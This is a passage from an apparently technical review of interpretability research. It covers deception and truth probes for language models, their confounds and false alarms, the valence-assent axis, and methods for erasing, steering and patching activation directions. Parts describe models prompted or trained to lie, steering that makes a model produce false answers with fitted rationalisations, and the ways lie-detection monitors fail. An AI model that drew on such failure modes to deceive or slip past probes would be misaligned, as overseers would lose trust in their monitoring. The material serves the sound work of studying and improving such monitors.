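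On the compliance test, all but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5, so they usually ranked a wrong answer that followed the instruction as more truthful than a right answer that didn't. The exception scored 0.956, but this doesn't show that it detected truth. It ranked answers backwards on the basic test, where it scored 0.196, and a backwards probe does well when truth and compliance conflict on every item.

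### Training on the conflict cases

The researchers trained their own probe on the same kind of simple statements as in the first two rows, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. In one example, an instruction to answer "No" to everything precedes a question about whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both replies and label "Yes" as true, so the probe cannot learn to classify replies as true just for following the instruction.

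Adding these questions accounted for most of the improvement. Compared with the chat version in the second row, which covered the same topics, they raised the AUROC from 0.885 to 0.975 on the persona test with a shared prompt, and from 0.105 to 1.000 on the compliance test. Reading the activations at the marker that ends the model's reply, instead of at the last token of the statement, had alone already raised the plain-text probe from 0.607 to 0.898 on the persona test.

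A probe trained this way could in principle learn the opposite shortcut and treat disobedience as a sign of truth. It would then pass both the compliance test and the shared-prompt test. Another experiment makes this unlikely. The researchers placed both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt, where the true answer is the more likely and obedient one, and the new probe still scored 0.978. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991 there, compared with 0.328 after the persona prompt. Its failure with the persona prompt therefore cannot be due only to reading an answer the model had not produced in that context.

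### A probe that passed every confound test

On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.990 on compliance and 1.000 on likelihood, persona belief and the persona test with separate prompts. But when both answers followed the persona's prompt, its score fell to 0.171. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably further confounds they have not identified.

The probe may be detecting whether an answer is sincere for the role. A character who is a conspiracy theorist doesn't believe the Moon landing was real, so if he says it was, "yes" might be a fair answer to "Did you lie?" The test with Nora might not catch this, because it attributes one odd belief about arithmetic to a character and doesn't require the model to adopt a whole worldview.

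Results on the small tests also don't predict how well a probe will do on the personas. On Llama, the probe trained on answers that repeat or contradict the prompt had one of the worst compliance scores, 0.032, but scored 0.901 on the shared-prompt test. Using the wrong brackets and departing from a persona are different kinds of disobedience, and a probe may react to one but not the other.

The compliance failure is less general than it appears from the Llama table. On Gemma 4, five of the nine earlier versions scored above 0.5 on that test, though two only barely did. But the failures with a shared persona prompt were often worse on the Gemma models than on Llama. The probe in the fourth row fell from 0.982 to 0.201 on Gemma 3.

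The new probe averaged at least 0.900 on each persona test in all three models. Its weakest results were for fictional characters, including 0.693 for the Harry Potter wizard on Gemma 3 with a shared prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models may have learned facts about famous fictional worlds so thoroughly that these are hard to separate from real-world facts. They tested only models of up to 70 billion parameters and only single questions, so a long conversation could produce other failures.

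Using a system prompt to give a model a role is also a mild test of a probe, because the model can still easily draw on what it would say as an ordinary assistant. *Did You Lie?* (2026), which introduced the "Did you lie?" probe, trained 13 models to lie and to reason as if they held a different belief. Lie detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the models to lie, but every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse when the models had been trained to lie.

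### False alarms on honest text

A deception probe can also fail by flagging honest text. Sarcasm and recitation are likely causes. Someone who says "What lovely weather" in a storm says something false without trying to mislead anyone, and an actor reading a villain's lies is not asserting them. A probe that responds to falsehood or to talk of deceit could flag both.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two published deception probes for this kind of error, using datasets that contain only honest text, so every detection was a false alarm. One probe was trained on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions and the other on role-play. The researchers present the tests as showing that surface features often explain apparent success at detecting deception. The probes' developers had already acknowledged that their probes may respond to deception as a topic.

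A probe that never flags anything would pass these tests, so researchers need to report false alarms together with the share of lies the probe catches. AUROC alone can hide a poor trade-off between the two. The truth direction in *Social Priors* had a median AUROC of 0.96 on new statements across 15 models. But when the cut-off was strict enough to keep false positives to 1%, it typically found only half of the statements it should have.

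Gupta and colleagues list negative sentiment among the features that may set off a deception probe, along with high-stakes vocabulary, villainous characters and role-play. Testing this would require both honest and deceptive text in each tone. None of the three confound tests by von Klinski and colleagues varied tone. Statements about cities and translations are nearly neutral, so sentiment would be little use as a shortcut for a probe trained on them. The probe's direction could still respond to sentiment if the model represents goodness and truth along a shared axis.

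## When a model represents good and true along one direction

A crossed design removes the correlation between sentiment and the relation from the data, but the two may still be linked inside the model. If pleasant texts and true statements shifted a model's activations in exactly the same direction, a linear probe for truth would also respond to pleasantness, even on carefully balanced test items.

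In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) report something close to a single direction for good and true in eight language models. They call it the valence-assent axis, where valence means what is good and assent means the model's agreement that something is true.

### One axis for values, words and facts

Most of the detailed results come from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Lu and colleagues gave it 175 statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option" and told it to answer A for support or B for opposition. They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. They then ran a principal component analysis on the activations for 134 of the statements, split about evenly between support and opposition. This method finds the line along which a set of points is most spread out, and it needs no labels.

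At layer 28 of 48, this line accounted for 26.3% of the variation in the activations. A statement's position on the line correlated at 0.892 with how strongly the model favoured "support". The researchers chose layer 28 because the line there most closely matched one from a second version of the task, in which the model rated each statement from 0 to 9.

They then found the main axis of variation in two other tasks. In one, the model labelled 80 charged words, such as "gain" and "loss", as positive or negative. In the other, it judged 100 statements about the alphabet, such as "'a' comes before 'b'", as right or wrong. The words' positions on their own axis correlated at 0.964 with their positions on the value-statement axis. The correlation was 0.995 for the alphabet statements and 0.988 for simple sums.

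Lu and colleagues also steered the model along this axis, which changed several kinds of output:

- **Sentiment.** Pushing in the "support" direction made the model rate news headlines as more positive.
- **Word choice.** When the prompt offered two words without asking a question, the same push favoured "correct" over "incorrect" but had no reliable effect on "apple" and "banana".
- **Facts.** On 30 yes-or-no questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the fitted effect of a full push against the truth would take an answer from a 90% chance of being right to about 2%.
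- **Stated reasoning.** The model often wrote an argument that fitted the answer it was being pushed towards. To defend the claim that "ice" comes before "house", it wrote that "i" comes before "h". Asked about toads and frogs, it stressed their differences when pushed towards "no" and their shared classification when pushed towards "yes".

On 30 debatable statements, such as "Aliens have visited Earth", steering changed both the model's conclusions and its arguments. A second language model rated 66.7% of the arguments as sound when steering pushed hardest towards opposition, and 36.7% when it pushed hardest towards support.

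### Why a correlation of 0.995 overstates the overlap

The figures 0.964 and 0.995 come from comparing the positions of items on two axes. When Lu and colleagues compared the axes directly, the correlations were 0.556 for the word axis and 0.640 for the alphabet axis. Across the eight models, these correlations ranged from 0.327 to 0.684 for words and from 0.382 to 0.804 for the alphabet.

Positions can agree much better than directions because both axes split the items into the same two groups. Suppose activations have only two numbers. True statements average (5, 0) and false ones (−5, 0), and each number varies independently around its average with a standard deviation of 1. Let the truth axis be (1, 0) and the judgment axis (0.6, 0.8), so that their cosine similarity is 0.6. True and false statements then average 5 and −5 on the truth axis, and 3 and −3 on the judgment axis. Over all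 statements, the correlation between the two positions is

(5 × 3 + 0.6) / √[(25 + 1)(9 + 1)] ≈ 0.97

The correlation between the two axes is only 0.6 within both the true statements and the false ones. Calculating the correlation separately within each group would therefore be a better test of whether two axes measure the same thing.

An overlap of 0.640 is still far too large to be chance, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. But if we treat the overlap as a cosine, only about 41% (0.640²) of the alphabet axis's squared length lies along the judgment axis, and only 31% of the word axis's does. The rest of each axis could hold information that distinguishes truth from pleasantness.

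### Good, true, or about to say yes

All three tasks required a verdict, and Lu and colleagues read the activations just before the model gave it. The axis may therefore encode whether the coming verdict is favourable, whatever the verdict is about. Even the task the axis is named after measures agreement as much as goodness. For example, someone who supports "Torture should be banned" is agreeing with a sentence about something terrible.

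The models' mistakes allow a partial test of whether the axis tracks the model's verdict or the truth, because the two differ when a model answers wrongly. On the alphabet task, scores on the axis predicted the model's answers better than they predicted the truth in seven of the eight models. For Gemma-2 9B, which answered only 51% correctly, the AUROC was 1.000 for its answers and 0.706 for the truth. The exception was Qwen2.5-72B, the largest model, with 0.938 for its answers and 0.999 for the truth, so its axis may represent something closer to truth.

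Steering doesn't settle the question, because a push towards "yes" and a push along a real truth feature both make a model more accurate on true statements and less accurate on false ones. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found this pattern when steering along a truth direction and concluded that it could not distinguish a truth feature the model uses from an answer bias. Lu and colleagues measured the push towards or away from the correct answer across true and false statements combined, so their results have the same ambiguity.

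The changes in reasoning are harder to explain as a bias in the final answer, because they also appeared when the model had to reason before answering. But the intervention added the axis at every token, and each step of an argument asserts something, so a general push towards agreement or rejection could affect every step.

Other work has found directions for agreement. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) trained probes to detect whether a model agreed with a stance it was shown, and the probes also worked on topics left out of training. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) studied a direction shared by sycophancy and factual error. In Gemma, one end of this direction promoted the output words "neither", "none" and "nothing", and the other promoted "yup", "agreed" and "yes". The paper describes this as an axis from rejection to endorsement.

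One direction can also affect two things that a model represents separately. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that agreement with facts and sycophantic agreement had distinct locations in activation space, but a single steering direction overlapped almost equally with both.

Lu and colleagues accept part of this. They included "assent" in the axis's name, and they suggest that it reflects a model's internal confidence more than external correctness. They expect it to have little influence on a direct calculation such as 3 + 8, where the model has nothing to endorse or reject. They also say the axis is not identical to the axes from the separate tasks.

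There is good evidence that the axis is not just a preference for one answer token. The tasks used different answers, including A and B, M and N, digits, and "right" and "wrong". The favourable option came first in the two-way questions, but the rating scale put opposition first and still gave a similar axis. The word-choice test is the best evidence for valence, because the prompt contained no claim to agree with. Some of its pairs, such as "correct" and "incorrect", are verdicts, so the test would be worth repeating without them.

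### An experiment that would separate the readings

The simplest test is to reverse the question while steering in the same direction. The table shows the effect of steering towards "support" under each reading.

| Question | If the axis carries "good" and "true" | If the axis carries a coming "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Is this headline positive? | more "yes" | more "yes" |
| Is this headline negative? | more "no" | more "yes" |
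| Is it right that "a" comes before "b"? | more "yes" | more "yes" |
| Is it wrong that "a" comes before "b"? | more "no" | more "yes" |

The last question is less decisive than the one about a negative headline, because a model pushed to agree might agree with the statement about the letters and so answer "no".

A second experiment would vary truth and tone independently, including grim truths such as "Smallpox killed millions of people" and cheerful falsehoods such as "Smallpox never harmed anyone". The researcher would record the activations at the end of each statement, with no question attached, so that the model has no answer to prepare. If the axis still separated true from false statements within each tone, and pleasant from unpleasant ones within each truth value, the case for a shared code would be much stronger.

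The request for an answer seems to affect the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues compared truth directions from plain statements with directions from prompts that asked whether the statement was correct and ended with an "Answer" cue. When they removed only the cue, the direction became very similar to the one from plain statements. Changing the last token from a colon to a full stop made little difference.

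Neither experiment would separate truth from what the model believes. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) offers a way to do that by sampling eight answers to each question, keeping questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, and asking the model in a separate turn whether each answer was correct. The activations came from the original answer, before that turn, so a probe could be tested on right answers that the model rejected and wrong ones that it accepted.

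### Moral value and grammar

A model can merge moral and grammatical "good" even when the test items vary them separately. *Value Entanglement* started with 17 actions, ranging from very immoral to very moral, and wrote each in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, for a total of 68 sentences. For example, "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" became "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes" in the version with the most errors.

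People distinguished morality from grammar. One group rated the sentences for morality and another for grammar, and the correlation between their average ratings was 0.05. For Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation was 0.46. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, the model gave −3.77 to the error-free sentence "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult," which people rated 8.22. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about donating "my retirement saving" to clean water projects, which contained an error and which people rated 4.95.

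Moral content affected the grammar ratings, but grammar had almost no effect on the moral ratings. Several other open models showed the same pattern, including Qwen2.5 72B (0.39) and Gemma 3 27B (0.40), so size alone doesn't prevent it. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did not show it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the rating removed the significant correlation in all 11 affected models, while adding examples left it in place in ten.

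The overlap also appeared in the activations. The researchers built a moral direction from 48 good and 48 bad actions, and a grammar direction from correct and incorrect sentences. At layer 21 of Qwen2.5 7B, the positions of the 68 sentences along the two directions correlated at 0.75. These activations came from the last token of each sentence, so the overlap is less likely than the valence-assent axis to be explained by a verdict the model is about to give. Models showed the overlap before and after they were trained to follow instructions.

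Intervening on the moral direction in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma-2 9B and Mistral Small 24B made their grammar ratings more accurate. In a parallel test, models estimated the price of an object mentioned in the same 17 actions, and the correlation between Qwen2.5 7B's estimates and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Ratings of unrelated qualities, such as the size of animals, did not change.

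The researchers call this ablation, but they reversed the moral component instead of removing it, so a component of 3 along the direction became −3. Setting the component to zero had not produced reliable effects on moral ratings. Reversal could improve grammar ratings by cancelling moral information stored elsewhere. If two separate components each add 1 to a grammar rating, removing one leaves an error of 1, while reversing it leaves no error (−1 + 1 = 0). The experiment therefore supports the claim that moral information interferes with grammar ratings, but it doesn't show that all of the interference comes from this direction.

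### Moral content or emotional tone?

Moral actions are usually pleasant to read about and immoral ones unpleasant, so Qwen2.5 7B might have been reacting to tone. Claude Opus 4.8 rated the original sentences for morality and pleasantness, and the two ratings had a correlation of 1.00, so those sentences cannot show which quality Qwen was reacting to. The researchers ran two controls.

For the first, they wrote 17 scenarios with no moral content, ranging from very pleasant to very unpleasant. In one, the narrator sinks into a hot bath on a cold day, and in another, the narrator finds a decomposing rat behind a cupboard. Each scenario again had four levels of grammatical error. If tone caused the original effect, models should have rated the grammar of the unpleasant sentences lower.

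The table gives the correlations for some of the 11 models that had shown the grammar effect. The first column of figures is for the morally neutral sentences and the second is for the original ones.

| Model | Tone and grammar | Morality and grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.04 | 0.41 |

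The correlation with tone was smaller than the correlation with morality in all 11 models, averaging less than 0.2 compared with 0.37. It was statistically significant only in Gemma-3 4B. But all 11 correlations were positive, and with 68 sentences a correlation has to reach about 0.24 to be significant, so tone may have an effect too small for this test to confirm. The range of tone may also have been narrower, since a dead rat is less upsetting than an attack on a crowd, and a narrower range would lower the correlation.

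The second control kept the moral content but weakened its link with tone. In one pair of scenarios, a market trader sells almost nothing all morning but runs after a customer to return an overpayment, while another trader sells out by noon and keeps an overpayment. These changes lowered the correlation between tone and morality from 1.00 to 0.57. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between morality and grammar ratings on the new sentences was 0.38. It fell to 0.30 after the researchers controlled for tone, but remained statistically significant.

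The second control is also limited because it focused on one model and used tone ratings from Claude Opus 4.8 rather than from people. Errors in those ratings would leave some of tone's influence in the result, as with the crude sentiment baseline described earlier. Even so, both controls suggest that moral content accounts for most of the grammar effect.

Rare wording doesn't explain the effect either. A model might assign low probability to both immoral and ungrammatical sentences, but the correlation in Qwen2.5 7B was still 0.49 after controlling for how improbable each sentence was. It was 0.40 on a set of sentences matched for probability across the levels of error.

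Tone had a larger role in the price estimates, correlating significantly with them in eight of the 19 models that had shown a moral effect. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation was 0.85 for tone in the morally neutral scenarios and 0.73 for morality in the original ones. But on the sentences that weakened the link, controlling for tone barely changed the correlation between morality and price (0.46 compared with 0.45). The two controls therefore lead to different conclusions about this model, and a direction that mixes moral value with tone in one task may not do so in another.

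### What a valence direction measures

A direction can also pass several tests for valence and still measure something narrower. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a text maze where an unavoidable wind carries the model onto a tile worth +15 or −15 points. In some runs the environment announced the outcome three steps in advance. The researchers built a direction that separates good from bad outcomes, then tested whether it depended on how the model learned of the outcome.

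The direction did not depend much on wording. In Qwen3-4B, a direction fitted on reports that gave the score as a number had an AUROC of 0.670 on new numerical reports and 0.648 on reports in words. But the AUROC of a direction fitted on announced outcomes fell from 0.830 to 0.580 when the outcome had not been announced, although the model received the same numerical report in both cases. Editing past announcements to promise the opposite outcome reversed the average difference between good and bad outcomes, while editing the report of where the model had landed changed it much less.

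Steering and removal also gave different results. Adding the direction at its natural strength changed 3.8% of the model's moves, while adding random directions of the same size changed at most 1%. Removing the direction barely reduced the difference in behaviour between good and bad announcements, from 0.313 to 0.303. The model could respond to the direction without relying on it much, at least at the layer tested. Reinforcement learning in the maze increased this reliance. Removing the direction at three layers reduced the difference by 19% after training, compared with 2% before.

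Li and colleagues conclude that the direction is related to value but doesn't measure how good an outcome is independently of its history. They note that this fits theories in which valence depends on expectation, as when an expected gift gives less pleasure than a surprise one. The main experiments used a small model, and its AUROC of 0.670 was modest.

Directions for the sentiment of ordinary text transfer better. In *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026) built one direction from Facebook posts, one from a mixture of sources such as letters and newspapers, and one from literary texts that included Danish hymns from as early as 1798. Positions along each direction had rank correlations with human ratings of between 0.64 and 0.70, whichever collection the direction was built from and whichever it was tested on. On Facebook posts, the direction from literary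 texts reached 0.66, compared with 0.68 for the direction built from the posts themselves.

Neutral sentences lay to one side of the line from negative to positive, which gave the data a curved shape. A middling score can therefore hide a difference that the sentiment direction doesn't measure. The study used only one embedding model, but Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found a similar modest curve in language models and judged a straight line a good approximation.

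Transfer also depends on the model and the training text. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* built directions from nine short stories and their paraphrases. These directions had correlations above 0.85 with reference ratings of emotion in all six sizes of Qwen3 and in Mistral-7B, but no detectable correlation in three older small models. In *Whether, Not Which* (2026), emotion probes trained on text without emotion words transferred better to text with emotion words than probes trained on text with emotion words did to text without them. The gap was about 11 points for a small Llama model and 1.5 to 3.6 points for larger ones.

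A direction that transfers well across collections isn't tied to one vocabulary or genre, but it may still measure more than tone. If pleasantness, moral approval and agreement are correlated in all of the collections, a direction that mixes them will transfer just as well.

### Wording the result

When a model merges two features, the description of a probe should name both features and the test conditions. "Qwen2.5-14B represents good and true on one axis" is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. A safer description is "Just before Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gives a verdict, one direction separates favourable from unfavourable verdicts about values, words and simple facts, and steering along it changes those verdicts." Li and colleagues recommend deciding before any intervention which input changes should alter the score and which should not.

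The same approach works for a contradiction probe:

| Finding | Supported wording |
|---|---|
| The score changes with the relation and also with tone | "The direction responds to both contradiction and negative tone", with the size of each effect |
| The researcher tested activations only just before an answer | "The probe predicts whether the model will answer 'contradiction'" |
| Steering changes the answers | "Adding this direction changes the answers", without claiming that the model normally relies on it |
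| A new probe, trained on crossed data, finds the relation at every level of tone and does not respond to tone | "The first direction mixes the two, but the activations also contain the relation separately" |
| No linear probe finds the relation once tone is held fixed | "We found no linear direction for the relation apart from tone in this layer" |

The last finding would leave open the possibility that the model might distinguish contradiction from negative tone in another layer or through a nonlinear combination of activations. Monitoring a model with a single cut-off on a mixed direction is likely to flag too many harmless negative sentences and miss cheerful contradictions.

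## Intervening to learn which feature the model uses

A probe shows what a researcher can read from a model's activations, but the model may ignore that information. To find out whether the model's answers depend on sentiment or on the relation, the researcher has to change one of them inside the model and leave the other alone.

### Information that a model carries but does not use

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased grammatical information from BERT's activations by removing certain directions just before the model predicted a word. They then measured how often it still predicted the right word. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions.

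| Erased property | Probe accuracy before erasure | Word prediction before | After erasure | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could usually tell whether a word began a phrase, but erasing that information did not worsen BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used the information in earlier layers. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, the erasure lowered its score by only 0.8 points. The figures for grammatical role are hard to interpret because the erasure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random dimensions did almost as much damage.

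A model that reads a toxic quotation in a harassment report may register the toxicity and still continue with a harmless word such as "removed". *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) studied probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, and traced which internal features contributed to a probe's score and which contributed to the next word. In Gemma-2-2B, deleting features that contributed only to the toxicity probe's score cut it from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. Deleting features that contributed only to the next word always changed it and barely affected the score. Deleting features that contributed to both lowered the score to 36.5 and changed the next word in 38% of cases, so the experiment doesn't show that toxicity had no influence on the output.

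### The procedure

A researcher can test a model that detects contradictions as follows:

1. Find a sentiment direction using texts that have nothing to do with contradiction, such as film reviews.
2. Measure the model's accuracy on the aligned items and the conflict items of a crossed test set.
3. Remove the sentiment direction while the model runs, and measure both accuracies again.
4. Find a relation direction using a separate crossed set, by subtracting the average activation for entailments from the average for contradictions. Then repeat step 3 with this direction.

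If the model relies on sentiment, removing it should lower accuracy on aligned items and raise accuracy on conflict items, where sentiment is misleading. The invented detector with 52% accuracy on conflict items got about 95% of aligned items right. Its answers changed by 46.5 points with the relation and by 42.5 points with sentiment. If these effects simply add up, removing sentiment would bring both accuracies to 50 + 46.5/2, or about 73%. Removing the relation instead would bring accuracy to about 71% on aligned items and 29% on conflict items.

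| After removing sentiment | After removing the relation | What the results support |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned accuracy falls and conflict accuracy rises, both to about 50% | Little change | The answers depend on tone |
| Little change | Both fall to about 50% | The answers depend on the relation and not on this sentiment direction |
| Aligned accuracy falls, conflict accuracy rises, and they meet above 50% | Both fall, with conflict accuracy below 50% | The answers depend on both |
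| Both fall | Both fall | The two directions overlap, or the removal damages the model in general |
| Little change | Little change | The removal was incomplete, or the model doesn't use either direction in these layers |

### Removing one direction

If v is a direction of length 1, the researcher can remove it from an activation h by computing

h′ = h − (h · v)v

For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from the activation (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). If ordinary texts have values far from zero along v, setting the value to zero could itself disrupt the model. The researcher can instead set every activation's value along v to the average, which removes the differences between texts along v without creating an unusual value.

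In the film-review experiment mentioned in the first section, Tigges and colleagues selected reviews that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly and that contained at least one comma, then removed the sentiment direction from every token at every layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, while removing random directions changed it by less than 1%. Removing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, although commas express no sentiment themselves. The model apparently collects the sentiment of a phrase at the comma that follows it, so removing sentiment only at emotional words would miss much of it.

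Selecting reviews that the model gets right is reasonable for measuring how far accuracy falls. But in a test for the sentiment proxy, the same selection would hide the most informative result, a rise in accuracy on conflict items.

### Checking that the information is gone

Removing one direction from a model's activations may leave the information that a probe detected intact. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, studied models that performed tasks such as tracking whether a string of digits contains an odd or even number of ones. Jiang removed the direction that a probe had found, then trained a new probe on the modified activations. In 58 of 60 cases, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. Removing the valence direction in Qwen3-4B similarly left AUROC nearly unchanged, as reported in the first section.

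Jiang explains this with an activation that stores the same yes-or-no value twice, as (y, y). If the probe reads only the first number, removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the second. The model's answers will collapse if it uses the first number and stay the same if it uses the second. Neither result shows whether the model depends on the information, because the second number still holds it.

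Iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, repeats the removal. As *Null It Out* (2020) describes it, the researcher trains a linear classifier, removes the directions it uses, trains another on what remains, and continues until no classifier beats guessing. The combined operation is

P = P_m … P_1 P_0

where each P removes what one classifier found.

INLP reversed some of Jiang's conclusions, showing that the models depended on information that had seemed unimportant in the first test. In that test, removing a single direction lowered accuracy by at most 4.9% on two of the tasks. But removing the directions that INLP found eliminated 78% to 98% of the models' above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of model and task, while removing the same number of random directions eliminated at most 4%.

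A better choice of direction can also solve the problem. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removed the direction between the average activations of the two classes. This protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the activations less. In the example with (y, y), the averages differ along (1, 1), so removing that direction erases both copies.

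*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if, and only if, every class has the same average activation. Its method makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − average of x)

Here W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P selects the part correlated with the label, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. For a label with two values, the method removes one direction. In a language model, the researcher can apply it to each layer in turn, because a later layer may make sentiment readable again.

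The guarantee covers only linear classifiers and the data used to fit the method. INLP's removal may also be incomplete in practice. In Jiang's tests of larger pretrained models, INLP reduced probe accuracy to chance in only 4 of 16 cases before reaching the limit of 256 directions. A researcher should therefore train a new sentiment probe after every removal and report its accuracy on fresh examples.

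### Comparisons that each removal needs

Removing many random directions can be destructive, so the researcher should compare targeted and random removal at a size where random removal does little harm. In Jiang's bracket-counting task, the Transformer lost 93% of its above-chance accuracy when INLP removed 100 of its 128 dimensions, and 59% when 100 random dimensions were removed. With 32 dimensions removed, it lost 83% with INLP and 4% at random, which is much clearer evidence that the directions INLP chose mattered.

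Removing a direction will have little effect if activations barely vary along it, whatever feature the model uses. This can happen with random directions, so Jiang also used random directions with about the same variation as the probe's direction. In one pretrained model, the probe's direction itself carried no more variation than a random direction, so the negligible effect of removing it did not show which feature the model used.

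The researcher also needs a task on which performance should not change, such as arithmetic, and one on which it should get worse, such as classifying film reviews by sentiment. If the model gets worse at arithmetic, the removal has caused general damage. If it still classifies film reviews as well as before, the removal probably left sentiment available to it. The study of moral value and grammar made a similar comparison using ratings of animal size.

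As another control, Elazar and colleagues gave the erased label back to BERT and retrained the layer that predicts words. Restoring the 12 part-of-speech labels raised accuracy from 61.9% to 97.3%, so the erasure had not destroyed much else that BERT needed. The final figure exceeds the original 94.1% because the added labels and retraining help even without erasure. For sentiment, the researcher could give the model each sentence's tone and see whether its accuracy on the relation recovers. The retraining would need crossed data, or the model could learn to use the restored tone as a shortcut.

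### Steering and patching

Steering adds a direction instead of removing it:

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. Tigges and colleagues began with an enthusiastic film review and pushed the model in the negative direction as it wrote the next words. Larger pushes produced more negative continuations. If a similar push makes a contradiction detector answer "contradiction" more often, sentiment can affect its answers. A strong push may, however, take the activations outside their normal range, so the result doesn't show how much sentiment affects the answers in ordinary use.

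Activation patching uses values that occur naturally. The researcher runs the model on text A, saves an activation, and inserts it while the model processes text B. To transfer only the value along one direction, the researcher computes

h_B′ = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B)v

The flood sentences from the crossed design provide suitable pairs for patching. "The horses survived the flood" follows from premise A and contradicts premise B, so patching between these two cases changes the relation but not the sentence or its tone. Premise A entails both "The horses survived the flood" and "The flood wrecked the barn", which differ in tone. If patching only the sentiment direction from the barn sentence into the horse sentence makes the model answer "contradiction", its answer depends on tone. Patching the whole activation would be harder to interpret because it would also transfer the change from horses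 to a barn.

Patching results depend heavily on how the researcher finds the direction. Tigges and colleagues patched sentiment between real film reviews and counted how often the model's classification reversed. Patching along the direction between the average positive and negative activations reversed 17.4% of classifications, compared with 0.6% for a random direction. Distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until patching along it has the desired effect on the output, reached 53.5%. The search may have found a better sentiment direction, or it may have found an effective way to control the model that the model itself doesn't use.

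### The valence flip test

*Negative Before Positive* also runs a "valence flip test" on 100 situations, each with good, bad and neutral versions (for example, being accepted or rejected by a PhD program). Each version's score compares the probability of next words such as "congratulations" with that of words such as "okay", "noted" and "sorry". A situation counts as a flip if the good version scores higher than the neutral one and the bad version scores lower.

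The flip rate was 69% for Llama-3.2-1B, 80% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 85% for Qwen2.5-3B. The paper compares these rates with a chance level of 50%, which seems too high. A model that responded only to the topic would move the score in the same direction both times and never produce a flip. If the two changes were independent coin tosses, a flip would occur 25% of the time. The results are therefore stronger evidence against topic detection than the paper suggests.

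The flip test doesn't rule out lexical polarity, because a model could pass by treating "accepted" as a positive word and "rejected" as a negative one. Adding versions such as "The program did not reject me" would help separate the effect of the words from that of the outcome. The test also measures only the model's output, so the evidence about its internal processing comes from the paper's patching and steering experiments.

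Patching had its largest effect 53% to 66% of the way through the layers for good news and 14% to 27% of the way through for bad news. The paper notes that words like "rejected" may be easy to recognize early. Because these layers differ, removing sentiment at only one layer could miss much of the model's response to either kind of news. Steering with the good-news direction made 92% to 100% of 50 neutral prompts more positive, but the bad-news direction gave inconsistent results and had the reverse effect in Llama.

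### Patches that open unused pathways

A patch can change an answer by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input x. Its three internal numbers are (x, 0, x), and its output is

0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

The first number doesn't affect the output, and the second is always zero, so only the third carries x to the output. Suppose a researcher patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction that combines the first two numbers equally. The internal numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch appears to show where the network stores x, but it works by activating the second number, which the network doesn't normally use.

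The researchers found a similar result in GPT-2. They gave it unfinished sentences, such as one in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands some milk to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". They measured how much a patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. Patching all the activations inside one MLP slightly increased that preference (an effect of −8%), but patching one direction within them had an effect of 46.7%. When they removed the part of that direction that the MLP's output weights ignore, the effect fell to 13.5%. A direction in the model's running total of activations passed the same check, with its effect falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

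Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this check can also reject a correct direction. In the toy network, the third number carries x, but its direction also has a part that the output weights ignore. Without that part, the patch keeps only 20% of its effect. They also point out that the direction in GPT-2 changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components contribute to the prediction, so one component can matter without changing the name by itself.

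The toy example shows that the check is not conclusive on its own, but the GPT-2 result is a reason for caution because patching one direction had a far larger effect than patching the whole component. For sentiment, the researcher can reduce the risk by taking the direction from average activations on separate data instead of searching for the direction that changes the answers most. Patching the whole component as well would reveal a discrepancy like the one in GPT-2.

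### Erasing sentiment can damage the relation

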